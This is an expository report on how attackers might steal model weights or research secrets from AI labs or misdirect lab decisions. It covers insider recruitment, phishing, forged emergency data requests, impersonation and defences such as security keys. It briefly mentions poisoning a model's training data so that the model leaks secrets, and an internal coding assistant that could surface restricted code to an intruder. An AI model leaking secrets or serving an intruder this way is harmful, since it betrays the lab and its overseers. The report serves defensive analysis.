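OpenAI advertised for a senior investigator who could combine computer logs and access records with interviews, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article about the urgent hiring of insider-threat experts. The company wanted someone with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance. In early 2024, it had advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience.

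Former intelligence officers know how intelligence services choose and approach recruits, which most corporate security staff have never had to learn. But they are used to agencies that can demand a candidate's financial history and forbid foreign travel, and a private company has much less power over its employees. No public information shows how many such approaches the new teams have found.

### The dispute over vetting

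Supporters of closer vetting argue that ordinary background checks cover too little. The checks look for criminal records and false qualifications, but not for debts, grievances or relatives within reach of a hostile government, which outsiders could use to recruit or pressure staff. Supporters want labs to look for these too, at least among people with access to model weights or the most valuable research. Security standards written for labs also call for some screening. Huxiu reports advice to examine candidates' finances and social lives, and even to use polygraphs.

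Polygraphs are the weakest part of that proposal. US law bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants. Most polygraph alarms would also be false, as with deepfake detectors on ordinary calls. In 2003 the US National Research Council worked through an example with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than the evidence supports. If the test were set to catch eight of the spies, it would also flag 1,598 innocent people.

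Screening at hiring also cannot detect a decision that an employee has not yet made. Ding had been at Google for about three years when he began copying files. Li allegedly did so about 17 months after signing his contract with xAI, and OpenAI found the recorder when Alfozan had been there for 14 months. Supporters can answer that this is a reason to monitor staff continuously rather than give up. The three cases support that answer, since monitoring at work eventually exposed something in each, though too late to stop the copying in Ding's and Li's.

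A more serious objection is that vetting will turn into suspicion of people from particular countries. After Alfozan's arrest, a conservative American blog published a post titled *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026), a headline that extends suspicion from one unproven charge to a whole class of workers. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. Nationality is also a very poor predictor of spying. Even if a lab employed 1,000 people from rival states and five of them were spies, which would be an alarming number, a rule excluding all 1,000 would wrongly exclude 995. It would also miss Americans who spy for money, such as Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer whom a Chinese recruiter approached through LinkedIn in 2017.

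Those who favour stricter screening argue that some staff are more exposed to pressure than others. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and a government can threaten relatives on its own territory far more easily than relatives elsewhere. This greater exposure is real, but it makes an employee a potential victim and is not evidence of disloyalty. Treating such staff as suspects gives them a reason to hide threats. A lab can encourage them to report threats by offering confidential help and perhaps moving them away from sensitive work without loss of pay.

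Labs could also lose researchers they need. The think tank MacroPolo found that, in 2022, 38 percent of leading AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. The nearest precedent for broad suspicion is the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022 and brought several cases against academics that later collapsed. In a survey of about 1,300 US-based scientists of Chinese descent, published in 2023, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had felt pressure to leave the country. The respondents were academics facing possible prosecution, so the figures may not apply to employees facing a stricter background check. They still suggest that heavy-handed vetting could drive researchers to take their expertise to the countries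 the vetting was meant to guard against.

Monitoring may also discourage staff from speaking up about safety. Software that detects unusual downloads or contact with outsiders will flag an employee preparing to warn a regulator as well as one preparing to sell secrets. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking labs not to retaliate against people who raise concerns about risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner says that after he wrote a memo calling OpenAI's security inadequate, its personnel department told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 over an alleged leak and denies that his security concerns were the reason.

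The most persuasive answer to these objections is to base checks on access and behaviour. A lab can apply the same rules to everyone who handles weights, regardless of nationality, and require a second person's approval for the most dangerous actions. It can ask all staff to report outside jobs and paid consulting, which would have given Google a clear rule to enforce against Ding. Executives would have to follow the rules too. Huxiu reports that security teams often have no power to overrule executives, and that about 90 percent of companies ignore the risk of someone compromising one. The system would still record a lot about innocent people, so staff need to know what it collects and be able to contact an outside body through a channel that the lab's investigators cannot monitor.

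## From a deceived employee to model weights or research secrets

What an attacker can steal by deceiving or recruiting someone at a lab depends on what that person knows and can access. Few employees can copy a frontier model's weights, so an attacker who wants them usually still has to get past several obstacles. But research secrets appear in ordinary documents, chats and conversations, so deceiving one employee may be enough to get them.

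### What one account opens

In the earlier example, a fake login page captured the session token of Dana, an engineer who makes training runs cheaper. With it, the attacker could probably read her email, the company chat, internal documents and some of the lab's code, and start experiments in her name. How much code the attacker could reach depends on how strictly the lab limits permissions. According to The Hacker News (2026), the intruders in the TanStack incident of May 2026 got into only some of the repositories that the two affected OpenAI employees could open.

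The attacker would then search the code for more credentials, because engineers sometimes leave passwords and keys in it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes submitted to GitHub, a site where developers store code, contain an unprotected secret. If the same rate held at the lab and Dana could read a history of 20,000 changes, about 110 would contain one. The attacker may need only one working key, though a careful lab scans its code for such mistakes and many of the keys would have expired.

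An internal AI assistant could make the search easier. Security staff at frontier developers told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues they increasingly worry that coding assistants with access to much of a company's code might show restricted material to someone without permission to see it. An attacker using Dana's account could ask the assistant how her colleagues had fixed the last failed training run, without knowing where the lab keeps that information.

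### The path to the weights

Dana's laptop should contain no weights. RAND advises labs to keep them only on servers and to let staff use them through software that makes copying difficult. Most work on a model doesn't require reading the whole weights file. An engineer can send the model prompts, measure its performance or train it further while the weights stay on the server. If Dana's account has only this access, the attacker can use the model in her name but can't copy the weights. They could collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a method called distillation, but this would take a very large number of answers and produce only an imitation. A lab can limit how many answers one account receives.

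To get the actual weights, the attacker needs a colleague of Dana's with more access, a flaw in the software that guards the weights, or a forgotten, less secure copy. Dana's account helps with all three. The attacker can learn from the chat who manages the weights and write to that person as Dana, perhaps asking for temporary access to investigate a fault. They can also search old messages for a copy that someone made for a test and never deleted.

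Multi-party authorization requires two or more people to approve a sensitive action, so another person would have to approve the request for the weights. That person has a reason to ask why Dana wants them, and can call her. The rule is weaker if approvers receive dozens of requests a day and accept them out of habit. Even after an approval, the copying should appear in the lab's logs, and an alarm can alert the security team when someone reads far more of the file than their work requires.

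Each extra obstacle matters because the thief has to pass all of them. If four remain after the first deception, and each independently stops half of the attempts that reach it, only one attempt in 16 would succeed. In practice, the obstacles are unlikely to be independent. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account might be able to approve requests and delete logs, removing several obstacles at once. This is why RAND puts so much emphasis on reducing the number of people who can access the weights.

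### How long the copying takes

Model weights are large files that take time to send out, which gives the lab a last chance to stop the theft. A thief would need about 44 hours to send 2 terabytes of weights at 100 megabits per second, and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. If the security team reviewed outgoing traffic once a week, the faster transfer could finish between two reviews, while the slower one would run through 26 of them.

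The sizes in the table are illustrative, but the differences between them are large enough that the exact figures hardly matter.

| What the thief copies | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 185 days |
| Compressed weights, 0.5 terabytes | 11 hours | 46 days |
| Code repository, 1 gigabyte | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| Research note, 2 kilobytes | Less than a thousandth of a second | Less than a fiftieth of a second |

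The second row covers a thief who shrinks the file first. Developers often round a model's numbers to save memory, and going from 16 bits per number to 4 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality. The thief would have to do this on the lab's computers, which gives someone another chance to notice.

A speed limit also has to cover every route by which data can leave the lab. If the lab allowed 1 megabit per second on each connection and the thief could open ten, the theft would take under 19 days instead of 185. Someone who can copy the weights onto a portable drive and walk out with it avoids the limit.

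Labs that sell access to their models face a harder problem because the models must always be available to customers. RAND notes that this restricts how far a lab can isolate its models. If a million people each receive 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the answers take up 1.6 gigabits per second. A thief who could use that much capacity could copy 2 terabytes in less than three hours. The lab can't hold its whole service to 1 megabit per second, so it has to limit individual machines or keep the total close to what customers actually use.

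If the lab interrupts the transfer halfway, the thief cannot run the partial model as it is, but even half a page of stolen research notes could contain the important idea.

### The shorter path to research secrets

If the attacker wants Dana's methods for making training cheaper, her account may already be enough. Her documents describe what her team tried and what worked, and opening them is part of her normal job. The attacker doesn't need to persuade an administrator or move a large file. Even a strict limit on outgoing data would delay a research note by only a fraction of a second. The attacker could also photograph the screen instead of sending anything through the lab's network.

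An attacker who learns a secret in conversation doesn't need an account either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, which is the design most language models use. Specialists at their workshop said such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Attention is no longer secret, because Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, but a lab's next idea of similar importance might be just as easy to explain.

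Labs can best limit the loss before an employee is deceived. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want labs to divide sensitive research into compartments, so that each person can open only what they need. A thief with Dana's account would then get her team's work on cheaper training, but might learn nothing about how another team selects data. Compartments can also hinder research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas.

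A lab may also notice a stolen account when someone logs in from an unfamiliar device or opens many documents in a short time. A patient thief can avoid the second signal by opening only a few documents a day. For especially valuable research, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest canary traps, in which a lab plants false details that can reveal a leak. If each reader receives a slightly different version, the lab can trace a leaked copy to the person who received it. But this works only if the lab sees the stolen material, and a foreign laboratory that uses it privately may never reveal it.

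### How RAND rated these routes

For its 2024 study of model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. It listed 38 attack vectors (techniques that help a thief reach or copy the weights) and rated how feasible each was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND groups social engineering with password cracking and the use of exposed passwords, as ways to compromise credentials. It puts bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate in a separate group, human intelligence.

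RAND's recommended defences roughly indicate its ratings, because it generally placed each defence at the lowest security level whose matching attacker could feasibly use the technique that the defence counters. Multi-factor authentication, password rules and basic security training appear at the first level, which implies that RAND thought even OC1 amateurs could steal credentials. A programme against insider threats appears only at the third level, because RAND counts insiders as OC3. RAND warned that insiders were one of the biggest risks to a lab protected only to the second level. It judged that eight of the 38 techniques were probably beyond OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5.

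The experts mostly agreed about credential theft and other digital attacks, but their estimates for human intelligence techniques varied widely. Across all techniques, they disagreed more about states than about amateurs and criminals, but they agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

Three of RAND's choices make its ratings higher than the chance of a complete theft of the weights from a well-defended lab. RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only basic protections, to consider the most capable attacker in each grade, and to count a technique as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights. But RAND rated single operations, and an attacker who tries repeatedly has a better chance. It also thought the experts might be underestimating what states can do.

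The 2026 study of algorithmic insights by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues lists 44 techniques, 38 from the earlier framework and six new ones. Only one of the six, poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets, depends mainly on tampering with software. The others are elicitation, leaks by former employees, surveillance from outside the lab, surveillance inside it, and reading someone's screen over their shoulder. Any of these five could reveal a method, though none would give a thief terabytes of weights.

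The specialists in this study rated human intelligence as highly feasible for every grade from OC1 to OC5. That is plausible for research secrets, because an amateur who could never get an employee to copy the weights might still get one to talk about the research. Credential theft also became more important. A stolen login would be only an early step towards the weights, but it can be enough to steal research secrets if the account has access to the right documents.

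The two sets of ratings are hard to compare directly. In the later study, each specialist answered yes or no to whether a technique was feasible, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score can therefore mean that most specialists thought a technique was possible, not that they thought it was likely to work. Only three of the 20 specialists had expertise in human intelligence attacks.

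### The intrusion into OpenAI's forum

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and taken details about the design of the company's AI technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to Vumetric's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024).

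OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023, but did not tell the public or law enforcement. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* reports that they decided against a public announcement because no information about customers or partners had been stolen. That reason makes more sense for a company protecting customer data than for one protecting research that governments might want.

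No public account explains how the hacker got in. OpenAI said it had "identified and fixed" an underlying problem, which could mean a software flaw or a weak login procedure that let someone use a stolen password. The case therefore isn't evidence that an impostor deceived anyone at OpenAI. It does show that a forum can hold valuable research even when it isn't connected to the systems that contain the weights, and that the public may hear of such a loss more than a year later, or never.

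The public record also doesn't show how valuable the stolen details were. The hacker may have taken an important training method, or fragments that made little sense without the work behind them.

### Limits on the value of a stolen secret

Deception may work better for stealing research secrets than for stealing weights, because the path from a deceived employee to a secret is shorter. But a secret obtained easily may be out of date, incomplete or impossible to use.

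Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some discoveries give a developer an advantage for only a few weeks, while others stay valuable for years. A secret can lose its value when something better replaces it or other researchers discover it independently. They cite a trend of computing needs halving about every eight months, which means a stolen method that halves the cost of training is worth roughly eight months of the whole field's progress. The largest gain that researchers described to Gladstone, a method that makes training ten times cheaper, would be worth about 27 months. The trend figures end in 2023, and if progress has become faster since then, the same theft would gain less time.

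Weights also become less valuable to a competitor with each new model. A training method can stay useful for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine an adversary that had learned the main techniques of reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers) before researchers published them. The adversary could have made every language model it trained easier to use, even though it had gained no finished model.

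Secrets lose value as they age, which is a bigger problem for someone who steals once than for someone who keeps access. A thief who holds Dana's account for a year can read each new result as her team writes it down, and a friendly contact who speaks to her every month can ask what has changed. Attackers therefore have a reason to maintain a deception for longer, which also gives the lab more time to discover it.

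Tacit skill, the practical knowledge that people use but can't fully write down, is harder to steal. An example is recognising early signs that a training run is going wrong. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None of those he studied succeeded from written information alone, or when their source was a go-between who had never built one. An intelligence officer who has coaxed a method out of a researcher is in the same position as that go-between.

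Unlike a laser, training code can be copied exactly, and working code contains many small decisions that nobody would think to mention in conversation. A stolen repository is therefore worth more than an explanation of the same method. But it may not record why the team chose one setting over another, or what to do when the code fails on different chips. A developer that wants this kind of knowledge would do better to hire the researcher, if the researcher is willing to move.

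The thief also has to work out whether the secret is true. An employee may misremember a number, exaggerate to impress a new friend or repeat a falsehood the lab planted. Testing a claim about large training runs can require doing one, so a false lead could waste a lot of computing time. A small idea is easier to check on a small model, though some methods work only at a larger scale. If the thief can't train models and sells the secret instead, the buyer has the same problem.

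These limits reduce the advantage but don't remove it. Deception works best for stealing a compact idea that an established AI developer, or a state backing one, can test quickly and use immediately. It works much less well for stealing a whole training system, which requires lasting access to code and probably help from people who have run the system. An attacker who wants a working model immediately and can't train one still has to steal the weights.

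### Hacktron's technical route

Attackers can also get into an employee's account without deceiving anyone. In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to access OpenAI employees' accounts, and reached private code through one of them. They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme and avoided reading sensitive material.

*Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) describes how researchers combined two flaws. The first was in Discourse, the software that runs OpenAI's public support forum. Discourse used a faulty component to process uploaded images, and a specially made image gave the researchers control of the forum's server. The second was in OpenAI's single sign-on system, which lets people use one account to log in to several services. This flaw let the researchers move from the forum to the ChatGPT and Codex accounts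 of people who had logged in there.

Some of those people worked for OpenAI. One employee's account on Codex, the company's AI coding tool, was connected to OpenAI's code on GitHub. Deutscher reports in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (2026) that the researchers notified OpenAI about three hours after taking control of the forum. They then took over the employee's account to find out how far the problem went, and told Codex to submit a harmless change to an internal repository to prove they had access. They went from studying the image flaw to reaching the repository in less than 72 hours. OpenAI fixed its part about 14 hours after the first report and paid the researchers $6,500.

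Deutscher dates these events to June, but Hacktron itself, quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), dates the takeover of the accounts to 25 July, which is more likely to be right.

The repository may have been very valuable. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told The Wall Street Journal that it contained the company's algorithmic secrets but probably no model weights, according to a Chinese summary of the report, 凤凰网's *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said its review found only "limited" reading of code changes and of information about the repository. The researchers stopped early and reported the flaws, which a malicious intruder would have had no reason to do. Because they stopped, nobody knows how much they could have copied before OpenAI noticed.

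None of the published accounts describes the researchers deceiving anyone. They did not pose as a colleague, send a false login page or call a help desk, and the employee whose account they used had only logged in to the company's own forum. Training that employee to recognise impostors would have made no difference. A security key would probably not have helped either, because the researchers took tokens that OpenAI's systems had issued after people logged in.

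Hacktron came close to impersonation only at the end, when it proposed the change from a real employee's account. A colleague could easily have mistaken the change for that employee's work. OpenAI did not accept the change. A criminal in the same position could have used the account to ask colleagues for more access, as the attacker does with Dana's.

The technical route depended on two flaws and stopped working once OpenAI and Discourse had fixed them, whereas a lab can't remove its staff's willingness to help a colleague. It also reached only employees who had logged in to the forum, while an impostor can choose someone who works on the secret they want. But the attacker didn't need to invent an identity or send weeks of friendly messages, and no employee had the chance to become suspicious and report the attack.

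AI is also making the technical route easier. Hacktron's researchers could not get their attack to work on OpenAI's forum with Claude Opus 4.8, but after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, they had a working version overnight. The work took three people three days, which is closer to RAND's OC2 than to a state operation, though they had already spent some time looking for flaws at AI developers. Labs can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, but Discourse was still running the faulty component about a year after the component's developers had fixed it.

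Attackers who can get into an account this quickly have less need to fool its owner. The same controls would have limited the damage whether the attacker broke in or deceived the owner. If OpenAI had kept the accounts for its public forum separate from those for its private code, neither Hacktron nor an impostor with an employee's forum login could have used a forum account to reach the code.

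## False instructions and false evidence aimed at lab decisions

An attacker can also gain by misdirecting a lab's decisions with a forged instruction or an invented fact, without stealing anything. No public source documents a case in which an impostor or fabricated evidence changed a frontier lab's decision about its models, safeguards or user data. The documented parallels come from governments and other companies. Labs publish little about who can approve what, so what follows about their decisions is inferred from how large technology companies usually work.

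### Granting access or an exception

One person can usually grant routine access within minutes. For example, a manager can approve permissions for a new team member, or an account manager can give a customer early access to a model. The lab can withdraw the access just as quickly, but it can't take back what an impostor has already read. Similarly, if an engineer turns off a filter for someone who claims to be testing a model for a government, the engineer can turn it back on, but that person keeps any dangerous answers the model gave.

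A senior official's name would help with such a request. In spring 2025, someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, texted and called US senators, governors and business executives. The impostor seemed to have the contacts from her personal phone, and some people heard a voice like hers, which may have been AI-generated. According to SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump’s Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles*, some recipients at first thought the texts were official White House requests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the impostor asked one lawmaker for a list of people the president might pardon. Others became suspicious when the impostor asked for cash or asked about things Wiles should have known. The messages also came from a number that wasn't hers.

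In June 2025, someone used an AI-generated voice to impersonate Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. Two of them received voicemails, and another received a text inviting them to talk on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The State Department thought the impostor was probably trying to get information or access to accounts, according to *Rubio impersonator used AI in calls to foreign ministers* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Officials did not explain publicly what exposed the impostor. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) reports that one official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated".

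Both cases fit a pattern that the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traces back to at least 2023. Impostors start with a subject the target knows well and almost immediately suggest moving to an encrypted app, where they may offer a meeting with the president or mention a seat on a company's board. They then ask for a money transfer, a copy of a passport, an introduction to someone the target knows, or a login code that lets them copy the target's contacts. Contacts and introductions make the next false message more believable. More recently, impostors have also sent links that prompt the target to approve an app's access to an account, according to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026).

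Even people with staff to screen their callers have replied to impostors. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *British leader exchanged texts with someone posing as Trump's chief of staff* (2026) describes how the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, exchanged a few messages with someone posing as Susie Wiles before he grew suspicious and reported it. Boris Johnson, as foreign secretary, spent 18 minutes on the phone in 2018 with a man posing as Armenia's prime minister. David Cameron, in the same job, had a video call in 2024 with someone posing as a former president of Ukraine. A lab's head of policy also talks to officials, probably with less protection. But none of these conversations is known to have changed a government decision.

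### Releasing or withdrawing a model

A forged order to release a model would probably fail. Testing takes weeks and involves many people, any of whom might question a sudden instruction. Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, an internal advisory group reviews the risks of the company's most capable models and makes a recommendation to its leaders, who decide.

Withdrawing a model can be much quicker. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It began to withdraw the update three days later, and restoring the previous version took about a day. A lab can usually reverse a mistaken withdrawal just as fast, although customers who relied on the model will have lost work. It can also take down a model released by mistake if the model runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall weights it has published.

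False evidence seems more promising for an attacker than a false order. Shortly before a launch, a rival could send the lab a fabricated demonstration that the new model helps people make a weapon. The lab would have to investigate because the claim might be true, and even if its own tests failed to reproduce the result, the rival would have delayed the launch. Hiding a real danger by altering test results would be harder, since the attacker would need access to the results or an insider's help. It could also do more harm, because the lab would have no reason to test again.

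An attacker could also forge a request from the government. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved organisations (Stratfor, *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI To Limit Release of Next Frontier Model*, 2026), so a false request of this kind would sound plausible. But a lab that regularly deals with the government knows whom to phone to check, and would expect meetings and lawyers to follow a real request. A forgery might delay a launch by a day, but is unlikely to get it cancelled.

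### Disclosing data to a supposed authority

Forged requests for user data have worked repeatedly at large technology companies. Police normally need a subpoena or a search warrant to get this data. If someone's life is in danger, they can instead send an emergency data request, which no judge has to approve. The company decides whether to comply, and can hand over the data immediately.

In mid-2021 Apple and Meta gave customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who had sent forged emergency requests. Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers* (2022) attributes this to three people with knowledge of the matter. Apple's guidelines allowed it to contact the supervisor of the officer making a request but did not require this. In the second half of 2020, Apple provided data in response to 93 percent of emergency requests.

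Many forgers send requests from stolen police email accounts instead of imitating a police address. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) describes criminals selling access to government mailboxes, along with real stolen subpoenas to copy. One offered lessons for $100. Some forgers told companies that a person would suffer greatly or die unless they replied at once. PayPal refused a forged request about a supposed child-trafficking investigation, even though it included a case number and a legal code. The FBI advises companies to look for doctored signatures and for laws that don't match the country making the request, and to contact both the sender and the authority if in doubt. Contacting only the sender wouldn't help if a thief controls the mailbox.

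The practice continued after the warning. A member of one group told WIRED that it had made as many as 500 such requests and earned more than $18,000 in one month, according to TechSpot. These are a criminal's own figures, but the group also had documents and recordings, including a video of a call in which a technology company's employee tried to verify a fake subpoena. WIRED also reported that an employee at Charter Communications, an American internet provider, answered a forged request within minutes.

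At a lab, a small legal or safety team probably makes the decision. Disclosure may be the hardest of these acts to undo, since the lab can't retrieve the data and a criminal may already have used it to find or threaten the user. Chatbot conversations can also reveal far more than an address, including illnesses, legal troubles and plans.

OpenAI (2026) allows disclosure of data without legal process if it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious physical injury. Anthropic makes a similar exception for imminent physical harm. OpenAI received ten such requests between July and December 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the following six months, according to *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic had none in the second half of 2025. With so few requests, staff have time to examine each one, but they get little practice. The figures don't show whether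 any requests were forged, since a company can refuse a genuine request for other reasons.

Refusing is also risky because answering a real emergency request may save a life. *Anthropic's New Privacy Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that people have repeatedly sued OpenAI for failing to report worrying conversations, including over a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. Such lawsuits give labs a reason to disclose more readily, which would also help people who forge emergency requests.

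OpenAI lets agencies submit requests through an online portal called Kodex. A portal can check an agency once, at registration, so staff don't have to judge every email. But a criminal who gets past that check looks legitimate afterwards. In September 2025, Google found and disabled a fraudulent account in its own portal for police requests. Google said nobody had used the account to make a request (Paganini, 2025, *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)*).

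### Responding to a supposed incident

Security teams have to act quickly, sometimes before they know what has happened. At a lab, an engineer on call at night can probably disconnect a server or lock an account without asking an executive. An attacker could exploit this by inventing an intrusion. A false warning might lead the lab to interrupt a training run or suspend a service. The attacker might also use it to distract the security team from a real theft, or to get staff to install a "fix" the attacker wrote.

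Staff can reconnect a server in minutes and resume a training run from its last saved copy, so the lab may lose only some time and computing power. Installing malicious software is harder to undo, because the attacker may already have copied files or created another way in. A mistaken public warning is also hard to correct, since some people will see the warning and miss the correction.

In November 2021 a hacker exploited a badly configured FBI website to email a false cyberattack warning from a genuine FBI address. The anti-spam organisation Spamhaus estimated that the emails reached at least 100,000 mailboxes. Checking the sender's address would not have exposed the hoax. But the text was odd and asked for nothing specific, and the FBI soon disowned it, so the hoax is not known to have done much damage. A more carefully written message to one lab, with a plausible list of servers to disconnect,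 would be harder to dismiss.

### False statements from hijacked accounts

Attackers have published false statements in OpenAI's name, though these deceived the public and not the company. In September 2024 fraudsters took over the X account of OpenAI's press office and announced a cryptocurrency token called "$OPENAI". They claimed that users could collect it free and use it to access future test versions of OpenAI's products. They linked to an imitation of OpenAI's site that seemed designed to steal cryptocurrency. The posts stayed up for at least an hour, according to *OpenAI's X account pushed a fake token as crypto scams soar* (Morse, 2024). On the same day OpenAI reportedly warned employees that hackers were targeting their social media accounts.

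Fraudsters used the accounts of OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in 2023 and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in 2024 to promote fake tokens. OpenAI has not explained how they got into the accounts, so these cases may not have involved deceiving anyone at the company. The fraudsters wanted cryptocurrency from the public, but someone with different aims could have used the same accounts to claim falsely that a model was unsafe or that its weights had been stolen.

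A false announcement could be more profitable when investors can trade the company's shares, as they have been able to do with Anthropic's since November 2026. Late that month, a rumour spread that an AI lab, in most versions Anthropic, had broken RSA-2048, an encryption standard that protects much of the internet. *Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind* (2026) reports that a cryptic X post by an Anthropic security engineer fed the speculation. Elon Musk also wrote that he had heard of such a breakthrough from a "few people". Anthropic's shares rose by more than 15 percent on 30 November. The company's actual announcement that evening concerned possible weaknesses in newer standards meant to resist future quantum computers (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*).

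Nobody has shown that the rumour was a deliberate fraud, and it doesn't account for the whole rise. Reuters had correctly reported that day that Anthropic was preparing an announcement about encryption, and Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, mentions other factors. The shares also held their value the next morning, when investors knew the truth. Still, people read a great deal into one employee's post, and an attacker who hijacked such an account could write something much more explicit. If they had bought $10 million of shares beforehand and sold before the lab issued a denial, they would make $1.5 million from a 15 percent rise.

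A hijacked account has moved a market before. In January 2024 criminals took over the X account of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and falsely announced that the agency had approved investment funds that hold Bitcoin. The price of Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC corrected the post. One of the criminals had taken over the phone number linked to the account by using a fake identity card in a phone shop.

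A false incident also matters more once a lab's shares are publicly traded. US rules require listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Convincing fake evidence of stolen weights could therefore lead a lab to alarm its own shareholders. But an attacker who trades on a false statement leaves records with a broker, so this is riskier than promoting a fake token.

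### Why large decisions are harder to misdirect

A decision is easiest to misdirect when one person can make it, believes it is urgent and feels unable to discuss it. The Arup fraud and the alleged $129 million scheme both relied on a supposedly confidential deal to keep employees from consulting colleagues. An emergency data request creates similar conditions without an elaborate story, since police inquiries are often confidential and a life may seem to depend on a quick answer. If the act is also hard to reverse, the attack succeeds even if someone discovers the deception an hour later.

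The main reason for scepticism is that large decisions at a lab pass through many people who talk to each other. An impostor posing as the chief executive might convince one manager, but the deception would then have to hold up when that manager talked to engineers, lawyers and the real chief executive. No such case at a lab is known, which fits this argument, though labs might also keep one quiet out of embarrassment.

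Adding reviewers helps only if they check the claim separately. Suppose five reviewers each have a 30 percent chance of accepting a false claim. If they judge it independently, the chance that all five accept it is about 0.2 percent. If four of them trust the first reviewer's test result, the chance is 30 percent, the same as with one reviewer.

Large decisions also don't always involve many people. In November 2023 four members of OpenAI's board decided in secret to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting the staff or the company's largest investor. Nobody has suggested that an impostor was involved. But the episode also supports the sceptics, because more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days.

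The sceptics are probably right about a forged order to launch or cancel a model, but their argument is much weaker for the smaller decisions a launch depends on. An attacker posing as a colleague could ask one engineer to skip a test, claiming it had been giving false results, and the people who later approved the launch might never learn it was skipped.

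## Defences that do not depend on spotting the impostor

An engineer who gets a call in a research director's cloned voice cannot reliably tell that it is fake. But a lab can set up its logins, approvals and permissions so that an impostor who fools her still gains little. None of these defences covers every route of attack. Security keys protect logins, and requiring a second approver can protect model weights, but neither stops an employee from telling an impostor a secret in conversation.

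### Logins that work only on the genuine site

When an engineer registers a security key with a site, the device creates two linked numbers for that site alone. It gives the site one of them, the public key, and never reveals the other, the private key. At each login the site sends a new random challenge. The browser adds the address of the page the engineer is visiting, and the device uses the private key to sign both the challenge and the address. The site uses the public key to check the signature. A passkey works the same way but usually sits on a phone or laptop.

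Suppose the engineer opens a relay page whose address differs from the real one by a single hyphen. Her device holds no private key for that address, so it can't sign the challenge that the attacker passes on from the real site. Even if it could, the browser would include the false address in the signed data, and the real site would reject the signature. Because the browser checks the address, it doesn't matter how convincing the page looks.

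In the summer of 2022, attackers sent very similar text messages to the staff of two American technology companies, Cloudflare and Twilio. Cloudflare required every employee to log in with a security key, and Twilio did not. Cloudflare (2022) reported that at least 76 of its employees received the texts within a minute. The texts linked to an imitation of the company's login page, at an address the attackers had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. Three employees entered their passwords. The attackers tried the passwords on the real site but could not get past the security keys. At Twilio, they got in and accessed the data of 209 customers. Twilio then issued security keys to its own staff.

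Cloudflare's login records are direct evidence that the keys worked, since they show attempts with the right password that failed only at the key. The comparison between the two companies is weaker evidence because it was not a controlled experiment, and Cloudflare sells some of the products it credited.

In early 2017, Google began requiring its employees to use security keys instead of codes from a phone app. It told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that it had since had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" among more than 85,000 employees, though this covers only takeovers that Google knew about. A basic key cost $20 at the time, so a lab with 5,000 employees could have given everyone a key and a spare for $200,000.

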